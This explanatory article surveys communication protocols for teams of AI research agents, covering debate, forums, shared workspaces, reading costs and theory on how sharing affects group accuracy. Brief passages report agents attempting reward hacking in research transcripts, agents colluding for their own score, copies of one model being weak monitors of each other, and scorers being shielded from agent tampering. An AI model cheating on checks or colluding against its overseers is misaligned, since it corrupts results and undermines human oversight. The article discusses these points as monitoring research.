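# Communication protocols for groups of AI research agents

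## Groups of research agents and how they communicate

A communication protocol for AI research agents is a set of rules for how several AI systems working on the same research problem share findings, criticism and code. A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads its task, writes down a next step, calls a tool such as a search engine or a computer for training another model, receives the output as text, and continues from there for minutes or days. In one study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude looked for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of other models. It searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, tested the result and began again. A single run on deception included more than 150 attempts.

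Such a loop needs some signal of progress. Often this comes from a scorer, an automatic check that measures how good a result is. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The agents sent predictions to a remote server, which returned a score, where 0 meant the strong model had become no better than its teacher and 1 meant it did as well as it would have after training on the correct answers. Much research can't be scored this way. As Du and Chung point out in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), a full list of the weights in a neural circuit describes it accurately but explains little. People in the field have to judge which explanation is worth having.

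### Why run several agents

The simplest reason to run several research agents is that their attempts differ. Ten agents on ten machines give ten chances at a good result, and with a scorer one can keep the best without the agents communicating.

Another reason to use a group of agents is that a model can only work from a limited amount of text at once. This text, called its context, includes its instructions, its own earlier steps and the output of its tools. A large literature search exceeds the limit. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that splits a question among subagents, each with its own context, and gets back condensed results. On Anthropic's internal test, this arrangement outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. But on a benchmark of hard-to-find web facts, the amount of text the agents processed explained 80% of the variation in performance,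 so much of the gain may come from processing more text rather than from working together.

Communication can let one agent's finding redirect another agent's search while both are still running, which neither extra attempts nor extra room can do. But although two copies of one model share what they learned in training, neither has any information about what the other has done since starting unless that information reaches it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents a team feature in which a new teammate receives the project's standing instructions and a starting prompt, but not the lead agent's conversation so far. Such gaps waste work. When the lead agent in Anthropic's research system told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

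Sending everything to every agent also has drawbacks. Agents in early versions of the same system distracted one another with updates, and agents that read every result as it appears may abandon their separate lines of inquiry too soon.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) suggests how much the communication protocol alone can affect accuracy. The study tested three protocols with the same model and the same 20 policies, with agents playing stakeholders. Before any exchange, the agents scored 0.735 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each category of answer equal weight. The score fell by 0.09 by the tenth round when agents chose whom to write to, and by 0.04 when everyone saw every answer. It stayed at 0.73 when agents read only the answers opposed to their own and then rebutted or conceded, because few answers changed. After 20 rounds, only 4% of answers had changed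 under this protocol, compared with 15% when agents chose their recipients and 17% when they read everything. None of the protocols improved on the independent answers, and simulating policy is quite different from doing research.

### The six choices in a protocol

The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) defines a debate's protocol as the rules for the "order, timing, and coordination of exchanges among agents". A research group that works for days also leaves a record and has to decide which contributions to build on, so a fuller definition covers six choices: who may write, when, in what form, who reads what, what is kept, and what marks a contribution as accepted.

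In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) ran teams of identical agents that shared a set of files and had no roles or manager. The researchers made the six choices as follows.

| Choice | Rule in the teams of Park and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Who may write | Every agent may write to the shared records; each also has a scratch directory of its own |
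| When | At any time, without turns, once the agent has claimed a numbered slot and declared an approach that differs from those already claimed |
| In what form | Short findings with a time stamp and evidence that others can reproduce; entries on the score board give measured results and their origin |
| Who reads what | Every agent can read all the shared records |
| What is kept | The whole log, to which agents can only add; further records hold adopted approaches and evidence against others |
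| What marks acceptance | A clearly better result; an agent may then adopt a peer's approach, but should keep one variation of its own |

Small changes to how agents share findings can affect their results. Wen and colleagues tried three ways for agents to read one another's findings: a keyword search, a search tool on a remote server, and a full copy of all findings on each agent's own machine. The full copy worked best, apparently because agents came across results they would not have known to search for. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, made a larger change by replacing a shared board with a manager through whom all findings had to pass. On three tasks, the teams then did worse than agents that never communicated. The manager also assigned the work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the communication channel.

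The easiest design choice to overlook is how a group decides to accept a claim. A group with a scorer can accept a result because it scores better, but a group without one needs a vote, a judge or some other test. If the designers provide none, the group can fall into an echo loop, in which a claim gains credibility because agents repeat it to one another, without any new evidence.

### Four arrangements

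A free-form simulation is a group without a fixed interface. The term covers two different arrangements. In one, a single model writes all the parts, as when a user asks for a discussion among a chemist, a statistician and a sceptic. This is inexpensive to run, but all the characters draw on one context, so none has information the others lack, and a mistake in that context can affect them all. In the other, several agents with their own contexts converse without rules on turns or format. Developers can use frameworks such as AutoGen and CAMEL to build such conversations, as well as much stricter arrangements. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) counts both frameworks among the widely used ones.

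In a turn-based debate, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own for a set number of rounds, often ending with a vote or a judge's decision. They may write all at once or one after another. Some debates have strict rules. In *HEDGE* (2026), three to six agents speak in a fixed order for at most 15 rounds, and every turn must be one of seven moves, including propose, support, refute and revise. A refutation opens a side discussion that uses up one of the rounds. Debate is good at producing agreement, which research does not always need. *ExComm* (2026) warns that when agents share their intermediate reasoning broadly, they may converge before they have explored enough.

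A forum is a lasting public board. Agents decide when to post or reply and what to read, so a post may be used hours later or never. In the teams that Wang and colleagues studied, each agent had its own context and its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and the agents shared only the board. Station, the environment that Du and Chung used, is a more academic version of a forum, in which agents publish papers in an internal literature and other agents read and build on them.

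In a shared workspace, agents leave files, logs, code and result tables that all of them can read and add to as they work. Much of the communication happens through the work itself, since an agent that writes a faster program has little need to argue for it. Agents can also interfere with one another's work. In Anthropic's team feature, a lock on the shared task list stops two agents from claiming the same task, but according to the manual, two agents that edit the same file will overwrite each other's changes.

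Real systems mix these arrangements. Wen and colleagues' agents had a forum for findings and a separate store for code, and Anthropic's agent teams combine a task list with a mailbox for each agent.

### Fixed channels and fixed workflows

Giving agents structure can mean fixing the channel through which they communicate or fixing the steps of their work. People often conflate the two when they ask whether agents do better with freedom or with structure. For example, "Post your findings on the forum, where everyone can read them" fixes a channel, while "Propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a quick test, train in full, analyse, repeat" fixes a workflow.

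Wen and colleagues tried a very similar workflow and found that agents did worse with it than with no workflow. When an idea rested on an untested assumption, agents following the prescribed steps went on to full training, while agents without them first designed a small experiment to test the assumption. The final system kept the forum and dropped the steps. The evidence is thin because it comes from development runs that the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

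Some rules about the work can help. Du and Chung added a supervising agent that held the others to their chosen research directions for a minimum period. They also added a pause for self-assessment every 50 rounds. When they removed both, the share of known findings that the agents rediscovered on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. These rules concern persistence and leave the order of the steps open. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study by Wen and colleagues, reports that agents also made much more progress under a light constraint, in which each began from a different, deliberately vague starting point.

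### Technical message standards

Engineers also use the word "protocol" for standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different developers find one another, delegate tasks and exchange messages. These standards specify how software connects, but not what each agent should communicate or to whom.

*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 protocols and found good support for delivery and format but little for clarifying or checking what a message means. The instruction "Book a flight to Springfield" can arrive intact and correctly formatted, but nothing in the standard makes the receiving agent ask which Springfield. Developers have to add that step in prompts or in the surrounding program. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026)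 looked for rules for collective decision-making and found that neither MCP nor A2A has built-in voting, turn-taking for arguments, or a way to preserve a minority view in the outcome, though either can carry messages that serve those purposes. Sander and colleagues note that the standard also does not determine what the connected systems store long term.

The system of Wen and colleagues combines the two levels. Its agents used MCP tools to post and read findings, and they could have held a turn-based debate over the same connection.

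### How to judge a protocol

The first thing to measure is the quality of results. A team should be compared with the same number of agents working apart, rather than with a single agent, because separate agents already benefit from having several chances. In an example from Wang and colleagues, five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Their average is 5.4, but the better of two runs drawn at random scores 7.1 on average. Park and colleagues therefore compare team@k, the result of k agents that communicate, with best@k, the best result of k agents working apart. Quality is harder to measure where no scorer exists. Du and Chung took the questions of published papers, withheld the findings, and counted how many of them the agents rediscovered. This test is sensible, but it gives no credit for a true finding that the original paper missed.

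Variety matters because a group that narrows its approaches too early may settle on a mediocre idea. Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods and computed the Shannon entropy of the distribution, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. The entropy is 0 when all agents work in the same family and about 3.17 bits when nine agents work in nine different families. The measure depends on how the families are defined, and high variety is not a success if the ideas are poor.

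Cost usually means the number of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Anthropic reported that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Token use can also differ between groups with the same number of agents. In the puzzle games that Park and colleagues used, teams that communicated had used nearly twice as many output tokens by the end as the same number of agents working separately.

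A group of agents can catch honest mistakes and reward hacking, where an agent passes a check by exploiting a flaw in it. When Anthropic had a model read about 1,600 transcripts of its research agents, the model found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). It found them largely because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, and the number it missed is unknown. Peers may be poor monitors if they are copies of one model. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* that agents with the same model and the same sources can share a bias and reach a false consensus.

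Finally, humans have to be able to follow the record. Yao and colleagues want every claim to be traceable to its hypothesis, experiments and evidence, with failed attempts and objections preserved. Wen and colleagues stored the important logs outside the sandboxes so that no agent could delete them by accident. Even a complete log can be unreadable, and Anthropic raises the possibility of an "alien science" whose ideas people can no longer check.

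### Kinds of evidence

Theory shows what happens if the members of a group search and copy each other in a specified way. It can separate causes that experiments mix together, but language models may not behave as the theory assumes. Experiments with human groups can show how changing the communication channel affects people, but people tire, forget and bring different knowledge to a problem in a way that copies of one model do not.

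Controlled experiments with agents give the most direct evidence about protocols, since they can hold the model and the budget constant and change only the protocol. They mostly use tasks with a scorer or a short answer, because someone has to grade hundreds of runs. Reports from working systems cover longer and more realistic research, but their builders seldom run the same problem again under a different protocol. Studies of how groups go wrong can show that a failure such as collusion happens, but they are a weaker guide to how often it would happen elsewhere. In collusion, agents coordinate for their own benefit or their task score at the expense of the group's purpose.

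## How conversation, debate, forums and shared workspaces operate

An invented task makes the arrangements easier to compare. Four agents, A, B, C and D, have to shrink a classifier, here a program that identifies the handwritten digit in an image. The program is a neural network, which passes the image through a series of layers. Nearly all of its file consists of 8,000 one-byte weights, the numbers it learned in training. A smaller version counts only if it still identifies at least 99% of a set of test images correctly. A scorer reports the size and accuracy of any version an agent submits.

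The agents start with different ideas. A wants to round the weights to four bits each. B wants to delete the half of the weights closest to zero. C wants several layers to share one set of weights, and D wants to train a smaller network to imitate the large one. At the start, no agent knows which of these ideas work well together.

### Free-form simulation

In the version that uses the least compute, a user describes the task to one model and asks for a discussion among four engineers. The model writes the whole discussion token by token, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next token. Suppose it has engineer B say that deleting half the weights will halve the file to 4,000 bytes. This is wrong because the file must also record which weights are left, which takes another 1,000 bytes at one bit for each of the 8,000 original positions. But the figure of 4,000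 is now in the text, and when the model writes engineer A's reply, it may well have A round the remaining weights and promise a file of 2,000 bytes. A later line can still correct the mistake, but the same model has to write the correction, working from the same text.

If the user gives the model tools, it can pause the discussion, train a version and write the real size and accuracy into the text. The model is then a single research agent writing all four engineers' parts, and its one context has to hold the output of every experiment. The discussion ends when the model writes an ending, and any agreement the engineers have reached by then is still only one model's opinion.

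In an open chat, each agent runs in its own loop. Its context contains the task, its own work and the messages that have arrived so far. An agent can't read while it waits for a tool, so software inserts new messages between steps of its work. Suppose A reports that rounding has reduced the file to 4,000 bytes but lowered the accuracy to 98.8%, just short of the limit. B is twenty minutes into a training run and can't read the report yet. C and D both reply that they will try to recover the accuracy with extra training, and both start the same run before seeing the other's reply. When B's run ends, B receives A's report and everything the others have written since, and has to work out which messages still matter.

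Even a chat without rules needs software that decides when a message wakes an agent. In a group of four agents, if every message woke the other three and each replied, one message would lead to three replies, then nine, then 27. Developers therefore have to cap the number of messages or let agents stay silent.

The chat also has no rule for when a proposal counts as accepted. When A proposes four-bit weights and nobody objects, the others may agree, or they may not have read the message. The software can keep the full transcript, but an agent whose context is full has to drop or condense older messages. After a day, the four agents may be working from different versions of what the group has found.

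### Turn-based debate

A debate fixes who reads what, and when. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out a simple procedure that many later studies use as their starting point:

1. Software puts the question to n copies of a model, and each copy writes an answer without seeing the others.
2. For each agent, the software joins the other n − 1 answers into one text, adds this text to the agent's context and asks for an updated answer.
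3. Step 2 repeats with the updated answers for a set number of rounds.

Let M be the model, q the question and aᵢ(t) agent i's answer after t exchanges. Then aᵢ(0) = M(q), and aᵢ(t) = M(hᵢ, {aⱼ(t−1) : j ≠ i}), where hᵢ is everything agent i has read and written up to that point. Since all agents use the same model, their first answers differ only because the model's output is partly random. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds to limit computing costs.

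For the classifier, the question might be which plan is most likely to bring the file under 4,000 bytes. In their first answers, the agents propose their four ideas, and B again gives the size of its version as 4,000 bytes. In the first exchange, D points out that B left out 1,000 bytes for the positions. A can't see this correction yet, and in the same exchange it decides to combine its rounding with B's deletion and estimates the result at 2,000 bytes. A sees the correction in the second exchange and raises its estimate to 3,000. B and C now support the combination while D stays with the smaller network, so a vote would be three to one for the combination.

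Nobody has trained anything yet. Du and colleagues tested the procedure on problems such as arithmetic, school mathematics and chess moves, where a model can often find a mistake by rechecking the reasoning. The mistake in the byte count is of this type. But only a training run can show whether the network still recognises 99% of the digits after the deletion. A designer could let agents run experiments between exchanges, but each exchange would then last as long as the slowest experiment, since no agent can revise its answer until all the others have finished.

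Most variants change the order of speaking or the way the debate ends. In a fixed speaking order, an agent also reads what earlier speakers have written in the same round. If D spoke before A, A would have seen the correction in time. But the agents have to wait for one another, so if each answer takes two minutes, a round of four agents takes eight minutes, compared with two when they all write at once. Early speakers also influence how later ones frame the question.

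The debate procedure does not guarantee agreement, so a designer needs some way to settle on one answer. Sander and colleagues list majority votes, attempts to reach consensus and a separate judge agent as the usual methods. The judge can also be a person, as in a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in which agents take turns to argue and humans assess the debate. A vote requires answers that software can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice answers, but four research plans in prose may all differ in some detail. For this reason, Du and colleagues left out their comparison of debate with a majority vote when they had models write biographies.

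Small changes in wording also affect a debate. One version of the request in step 2 asks for an updated answer "based off the opinion of other agents", and another tells the agent to use those opinions "as additional advice". Du and colleagues used the second version to make agents keep their own answers for longer. They also tried giving the copies different characters, such as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and staging a debate between two models, ChatGPT and Bard. Both changes are ways to make the first answers differ more than they would by chance.

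### Forum

An agent uses a forum in separate visits, each triggered by a timer or by something new on the board. In AgentPanel, a public forum where people and agents discuss scientific questions, software then checks that the agent is free, its schedule allows a visit and it has some of its daily quota left. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026, *AgentPanel*) introduced the quota partly to stop agents from replying to one another endlessly, a problem open chats also have.

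If the agent passes the check, the software first shows it the post that triggered the visit, a record of its own past actions and a short list of threads. AgentPanel ranks the threads by signals such as recency and number of reactions. The agent may follow the list or search for something else. A setting in its profile determines whether it reads only the original question, a few of the answers or most of the discussion. It can then write an answer, reply to one, vote or leave without doing anything. Anything it posts can trigger visits by other agents.

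Suppose C has trained a version in which several layers share their weights. It has 4,800 weights instead of 8,000 and an accuracy of 99.2%, and C posts the result with its code. A is in the middle of a run, so the software doesn't wake it. B has used up its quota. D wakes and finds C's post on its list, next to an old thread about rounding and a question about the test images. D reads the post and the old thread. It has nothing to report yet, so it abstains, but in its next experiment it tries shared weights in its smaller network. Two hours later, A's timer starts a visit. A searches the board for ways to recover accuracy after rounding and finds a reply that B wrote that morning.

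C's post has changed D's work, but C cannot know this because abstaining leaves no trace on the board. If the forum ranks threads by number of reactions, posts that attract a few early readers then attract more, while a good result without replies is easily missed. A forum for the classifier could instead rank posts by measured file size, but this would put B's useful advice on recovering accuracy at the bottom, because it comes with no file.

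A vote on a forum guides readers but doesn't commit any agent to accepting a result. Each agent decides for itself whether to build on that result, so the forum can hold contradictory claims for as long as agents keep working on them.

### Shared workspace

For the classifier, the shared files would be a log of findings, a table of scores and the current best version of the program.

To avoid duplicate runs like the one in the chat, Park and colleagues had each agent first claim a slot. An agent tries to create a folder named slot-0. The operating system treats this as one indivisible step, so if two agents try at the same moment, one succeeds and the other receives an error and moves on to slot-1. Each agent then writes its approach into its folder, along with something it will deliberately not assume, and reads what the others have written. An agent has to pick another approach if one with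 a lower number has already chosen the same one.

Each agent then repeatedly changes something, has the scorer test it, records the result and looks at what the others have recorded. B's first entry might be "14:05, half the weights deleted, 5,000 bytes, 98.5%, fails". An hour later, B adds that deleting only a quarter of them passes, at 7,000 bytes. Meanwhile, A has brought its four-bit version back above 99%, still at 4,000 bytes. A can work out from B's entries, without running anything, that combining the two ideas would not reduce the size, because deleting a quarter of the four-bit weights would save 1,000 bytes and recording which ones were deleted would add 1,000. C's entry is more useful, because C's 4,800 weights would take up only 2,400 bytes with A's rounding. A copies C's code, applies the rounding and trains the result.

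Agents can only add to the log, so B's failure stays on record, as does any mistaken entry, with the correction further down. In the file with the best classifier, however, each new version replaces the last. Suppose A has a passing version of 2,400 bytes and D has one of 2,900, and both check the current best, which is 4,000 bytes. A installs its version. D, relying on its earlier check, then replaces A's version with its own, leaving the group with a classifier 500 bytes larger than A's.

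A file lock prevents this. An agent must take the lock before it changes the file, and only one agent can hold it at a time. D has to wait until A has finished. It then checks again, finds a file of 2,400 bytes and leaves it alone.

The lock only helps if D checks again. In the teams that Park and colleagues ran on a similar task, the operating system decided which agent got which slot, but rechecking the best version while holding the lock was only an instruction in the prompt. The limit on each agent's graphics memory also relied partly on instructions. For unforeseen conflicts, the researchers provided an empty file where agents could write their own conventions after a collision. Such rules are easy to add, but nothing stops an agent from ignoring them.

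Another instruction in the same prompt is that an agent should switch to a structurally different approach after three attempts in a row without a better score. This goes beyond specifying a communication channel because it concerns the research itself, though it doesn't prescribe the steps.

Whether a workspace accepts a result depends on the scorer, so the agents must not be able to influence the scorer. Park and colleagues kept their test images outside the agents' environment. An agent could request a test only after its classifier had reached the required accuracy on a separate set of images, and the test returned the overall accuracy without showing any images or individual errors. An agent that could see which images its classifier got wrong might tune the classifier to those images, and the other agents would then build on a score that was a poor measure of accuracy on new images.

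### What it costs to read

Many agents may read the same message, so in a large group, reading accounts for most of the tokens used in communication. If n agents in a debate each write a message of L tokens in each of r exchanges and read all the others' messages, they read n(n − 1)rL tokens in total. With three exchanges and messages of 1,000 tokens, five agents read 60,000 tokens. Fifty agents read 7.35 million, more than 120 times as many, but write only 150,000.

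The formula counts each message once per reader, but a model processes its whole context again whenever it writes an answer, unless the provider stores the earlier computation. If the agents process all the earlier exchanges again each time, the total becomes n(n − 1)L · r(r + 1)/2, which is twice as large for three exchanges. The context limit can also be a problem, because each of the 50 agents ends up with 147,000 tokens of other agents' answers in its context.

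Du and colleagues ran into this limit with larger groups, and had a model summarise the other agents' answers first. This shortens what each agent reads, but it reduces the total only if the agents share a summary. If the model writes a separate summary for each agent, leaving out that agent's own answer, it has to read as much as the agents would have read. If it reads all 50 answers once per exchange and writes one shared summary of 1,000 tokens, the total for three exchanges falls to 300,000 tokens, but all the agents then depend on what that summary includes.

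Agents on a forum read fewer tokens than in a debate because they skip most posts. If each of 50 agents visits three times and reads three 1,000-token posts per visit, they read 450,000 tokens in total, about a sixteenth as many as in the debate. The total grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than to its square. But if each agent also writes one post per visit, the 150 posts have an average of three readers each instead of 49. Even if agents picked their nine posts at random from all those by others, about one post in 20 would have no readers. A ranking that favours popular threads would leave more posts unread.

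The forum saves no tokens for the four agents with the classifier. Each has only three colleagues, so the three posts it reads per visit are all there are, and both arrangements use 36,000 tokens.

A workspace can use even fewer tokens, because a row in a table of scores may take up only 30. If the four agents make 50 attempts each and read every new row by the others once, they read 18,000 tokens in all. If each agent instead rereads the whole table after each of its own attempts, they read about 600,000. Reading code and long log entries adds to these totals, but an agent needs to open them only when a score makes them look worthwhile.

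### Predecessors from the 1970s and 1980s

Computer scientists built systems with many of the same parts long before language models. One was Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues also present it as a general way to make independent processes cooperate. Its separate programs, called knowledge sources, communicated through a shared store called the blackboard. According to *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving Using Many, Diverse, Cooperating Sources*, the blackboard held hypotheses at several levels, all with the same fixed set of attributes. Explicit links recorded which hypotheses supported which, and competing partial solutions could exist side by side. The fixed format also helped the system decide which knowledge source to run next. Agents in a modern workspace mostly write free text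 and choose their own next step, so they have to work out for themselves how one finding bears on another.

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes another early design, in which networked computers have no common store and distribute work by negotiation. A computer with a task acts as its manager and announces it with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Suitable idle computers send bids. The manager awards the contract, and the contractor reports back when it has finished. No computer is permanently a manager, and a contractor can divide its task and announce the parts for bidding.

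With the classifier, A might announce that it needs twelve versions trained, that bidders must have a free graphics processor, and that bids should state how long the work will take. B and D would bid, and C, which is busy, could ignore the announcement. Smith designed the message fields partly to save traffic: computers that don't meet the conditions send no bid, and bids contain only what the manager asked for. He thought the protocol best suited to problems that split into fairly independent parts. Training twelve versions splits up this way, but finding out that rounding works well with shared weights doesn't, because nobody could have described that task in advance.

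In *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981) argued that science's success depends on many people working at the same time and taking different approaches, and they adapted a programming language, Ether, to imitate this. An earlier version of the language, described in *ETHER* (Kornfeld, 1979), already had a form of built-in criticism. A program could pursue several subgoals in parallel while "opponents" tried to show that a subgoal was unattainable. If an opponent succeeded, work on that subgoal stopped. Park and colleagues similarly prompt every agent to spend part of its effort trying to falsify the leading approach or its own, but they let the agents decide what to do with the result.

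### The forms side by side

The table shows the usual settings. Designers can change most of them separately, for instance by adding a judge to a forum or a table of scores to a debate.

| Choice | One model writing all parts | Open chat | Turn-based debate | Forum | Shared workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may write | The one model | Every agent | Every agent, and sometimes a judge | Every agent, within a quota | Every agent, but only one at a time in the file with the best result |
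| When | In one continuous text | Between any two steps of an agent's work | In set rounds, all at once or in a fixed order | On visits that a new post or a timer triggers | At any time during the work |
| In what form | Dialogue | Free messages | A full answer, with a revision in each round | Posts, replies and votes | Log entries, scores, code and other files |
| Who reads what | The model reads the whole text so far | Every agent reads every message | Every agent reads all the others' latest answers, or a summary | Each agent reads a few threads of its choice | Each agent opens the records and files it needs |
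| What is kept | The transcript | The transcript, though agents may lose older parts from their contexts | The final answer, and usually the transcript | All posts, including those without readers | The log with its failures, the scores and the code |
| What marks acceptance | Nothing beyond the ending that the model writes | No fixed rule | Agreement, a vote or a judge's decision | Each agent's own decision to build on a post | A better score on the common test |

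## Theory: when sharing results helps a group

Every protocol determines how quickly one agent's finding reaches the others. Mathematicians, social scientists and philosophers have built simple models of this choice, mostly with human groups in mind. Their advice differs largely because the groups they model have different tasks. Some vote on an answer, some search for a better solution, and some divide a research topic among their members.

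### Pooling judgements

In the oldest of these models, from 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet considered voters who choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. For nine voters, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of C(9, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ for k from 5 to 9, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of nine. With p = 0.6 this comes to 73%, and 99 such voters would reach 98%. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single voter. With p = 0.4, for example, nine voters reach only 27%.

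Condorcet's voters gain accuracy without communicating at all, because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. If they make the same mistakes, most of the gain disappears. To see how much, let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the correlation between any two agents' values. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance r·p(1 − p). Adding up the n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of correct votes, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states as:

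Var = p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For m independent agents, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine agents with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to m = 9/5 = 1.8 independent ones. Adding more agents hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses m in a normal approximation to estimate how often the majority is right. For nine agents with p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, the estimate is 61%, barely better than the 60% for one agent.

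Copies of one model make correlated errors because they share their training, including any misconceptions, so a question that is hard for one copy is hard for all of them. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as the number of copies grows, the accuracy of their vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

A majority vote among copies of a model can be less accurate than a single copy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. The correlation between copies is 0.375, so by the formula nine copies are equivalent to 2.25 independent agents. But their majority vote is right only 55% of the time, because it usually overrides the occasional correct answers on the hard half as well as the occasional mistakes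 on the easy half. With more copies, accuracy falls towards 50%. The effective number of agents describes how much the vote varies, so it doesn't show whether the group consistently chooses the wrong answer.

Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models judging other models' output was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority was right 8 to 22 percentage points less often than the majority of nine independent judges would have been. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions for trading shares. They tended to be right or wrong at the same time, with a correlation of 0.96. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if their errors had been independent.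 Markets are unusually hard to predict, so this correlation is probably not typical of research questions.

Agents that share only their verdicts tend to become more alike without gaining information. Some theorists describe debate as a martingale, meaning that expected accuracy stays the same from one round to the next. Sharing reasons can do better if the reasons are easy to check. In the invented debate about the classifier, D's correction of the byte count persuaded A because A could redo the sum. The theory therefore supports collecting independent answers first and then sharing arguments that others can verify.

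### Searching a rugged landscape

Most research groups try to improve the solutions they have rather than choose between two fixed answers. A change that helps one solution may be useless or harmful in another. For example, deleting a quarter of the weights shrank B's classifier but would not have shrunk A's.

The NK model, which theorists borrowed from biology, captures this kind of dependence. A solution consists of N choices, usually yes or no, and the contribution of each choice to the score depends on K other choices. With K = 0, an agent can reach the best solution by improving each choice separately. As K grows, the landscape of scores becomes rugged, with many peaks where changing any one choice lowers the score.

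In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman placed simulated agents on such a landscape and connected them in different networks. In each round, an agent copies the best solution among its neighbours if that solution scores higher than its own. Otherwise, it changes one of its own choices and keeps the change if its score improves.

Sharing can do harm even in a landscape with only two yes/no choices. Suppose no/no scores 6, yes/no scores 5, no/yes scores 4 and yes/yes scores 9. An agent at no/no is stuck, because changing either choice lowers its score. An agent at no/yes has a lower score but is one change away from 9. If it sees the first agent's 6 before it makes that change, it copies no/no, and both are stuck. If it had found yes/yes before they compared scores, both would have ended up with 9.

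Lazer and Friedman found that, on rugged landscapes, networks that spread solutions quickly scored higher early on but lower in the long run. Slower networks preserved different solutions for longer, so the group searched more of the landscape. Moderately connected networks did best over intermediate periods. The right amount of sharing therefore depends on the deadline, and a team of agents with an hour of computing time left has little reason to keep exploring its weaker ideas.

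The rule for choosing whom to copy matters as well as the network. In *Better than Best*, the philosopher Wu adapted the model so that agents copy any neighbour with a better solution than their own, rather than the neighbour with the best one. The group then explores more solutions before settling on one, but only if agents don't copy too often. A score table with the current leader at the top encourages agents to copy the best solution, which is the less favourable rule.

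Agents can also share a single change rather than a whole solution. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated a group in which every agent adopted any change that had helped another agent. When the scores of similar solutions were unrelated, this made almost no difference to the final result and could sometimes do harm, because a change that suits one agent's solution may not suit another's. When similar solutions had similar scores, sharing helped a great deal. In one setting with 96 choices, agents needed about 280 steps on average instead of nearly 1,000.

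For research agents, this is the difference between a tip on a forum and a working program in a shared workspace. An agent that copies the program also gets the choices that made the change work, while one that follows the tip has to retest the change in its own version of the program.

### Choosing between two methods

In the landscape models, an agent learns a solution's exact score by trying it. Real experiments are noisier, so a good method can look bad by chance. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) studies what happens when scientists share noisy results.

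His example has four medical researchers, an established treatment and a new one. The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each tests the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one. It really is better, but both experiments happen to go slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule each multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

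If everyone sees both results, the four probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below one half, so the four researchers use the old treatment. Its success rate is already known, and using it reveals nothing about the new one, so the group never discovers its mistake. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But if the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have run another experiment.

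Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. He compared three networks. In a circle, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds one scientist connected to everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The circle settled on the better method most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six scientists. Among the networks of six, the share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group.

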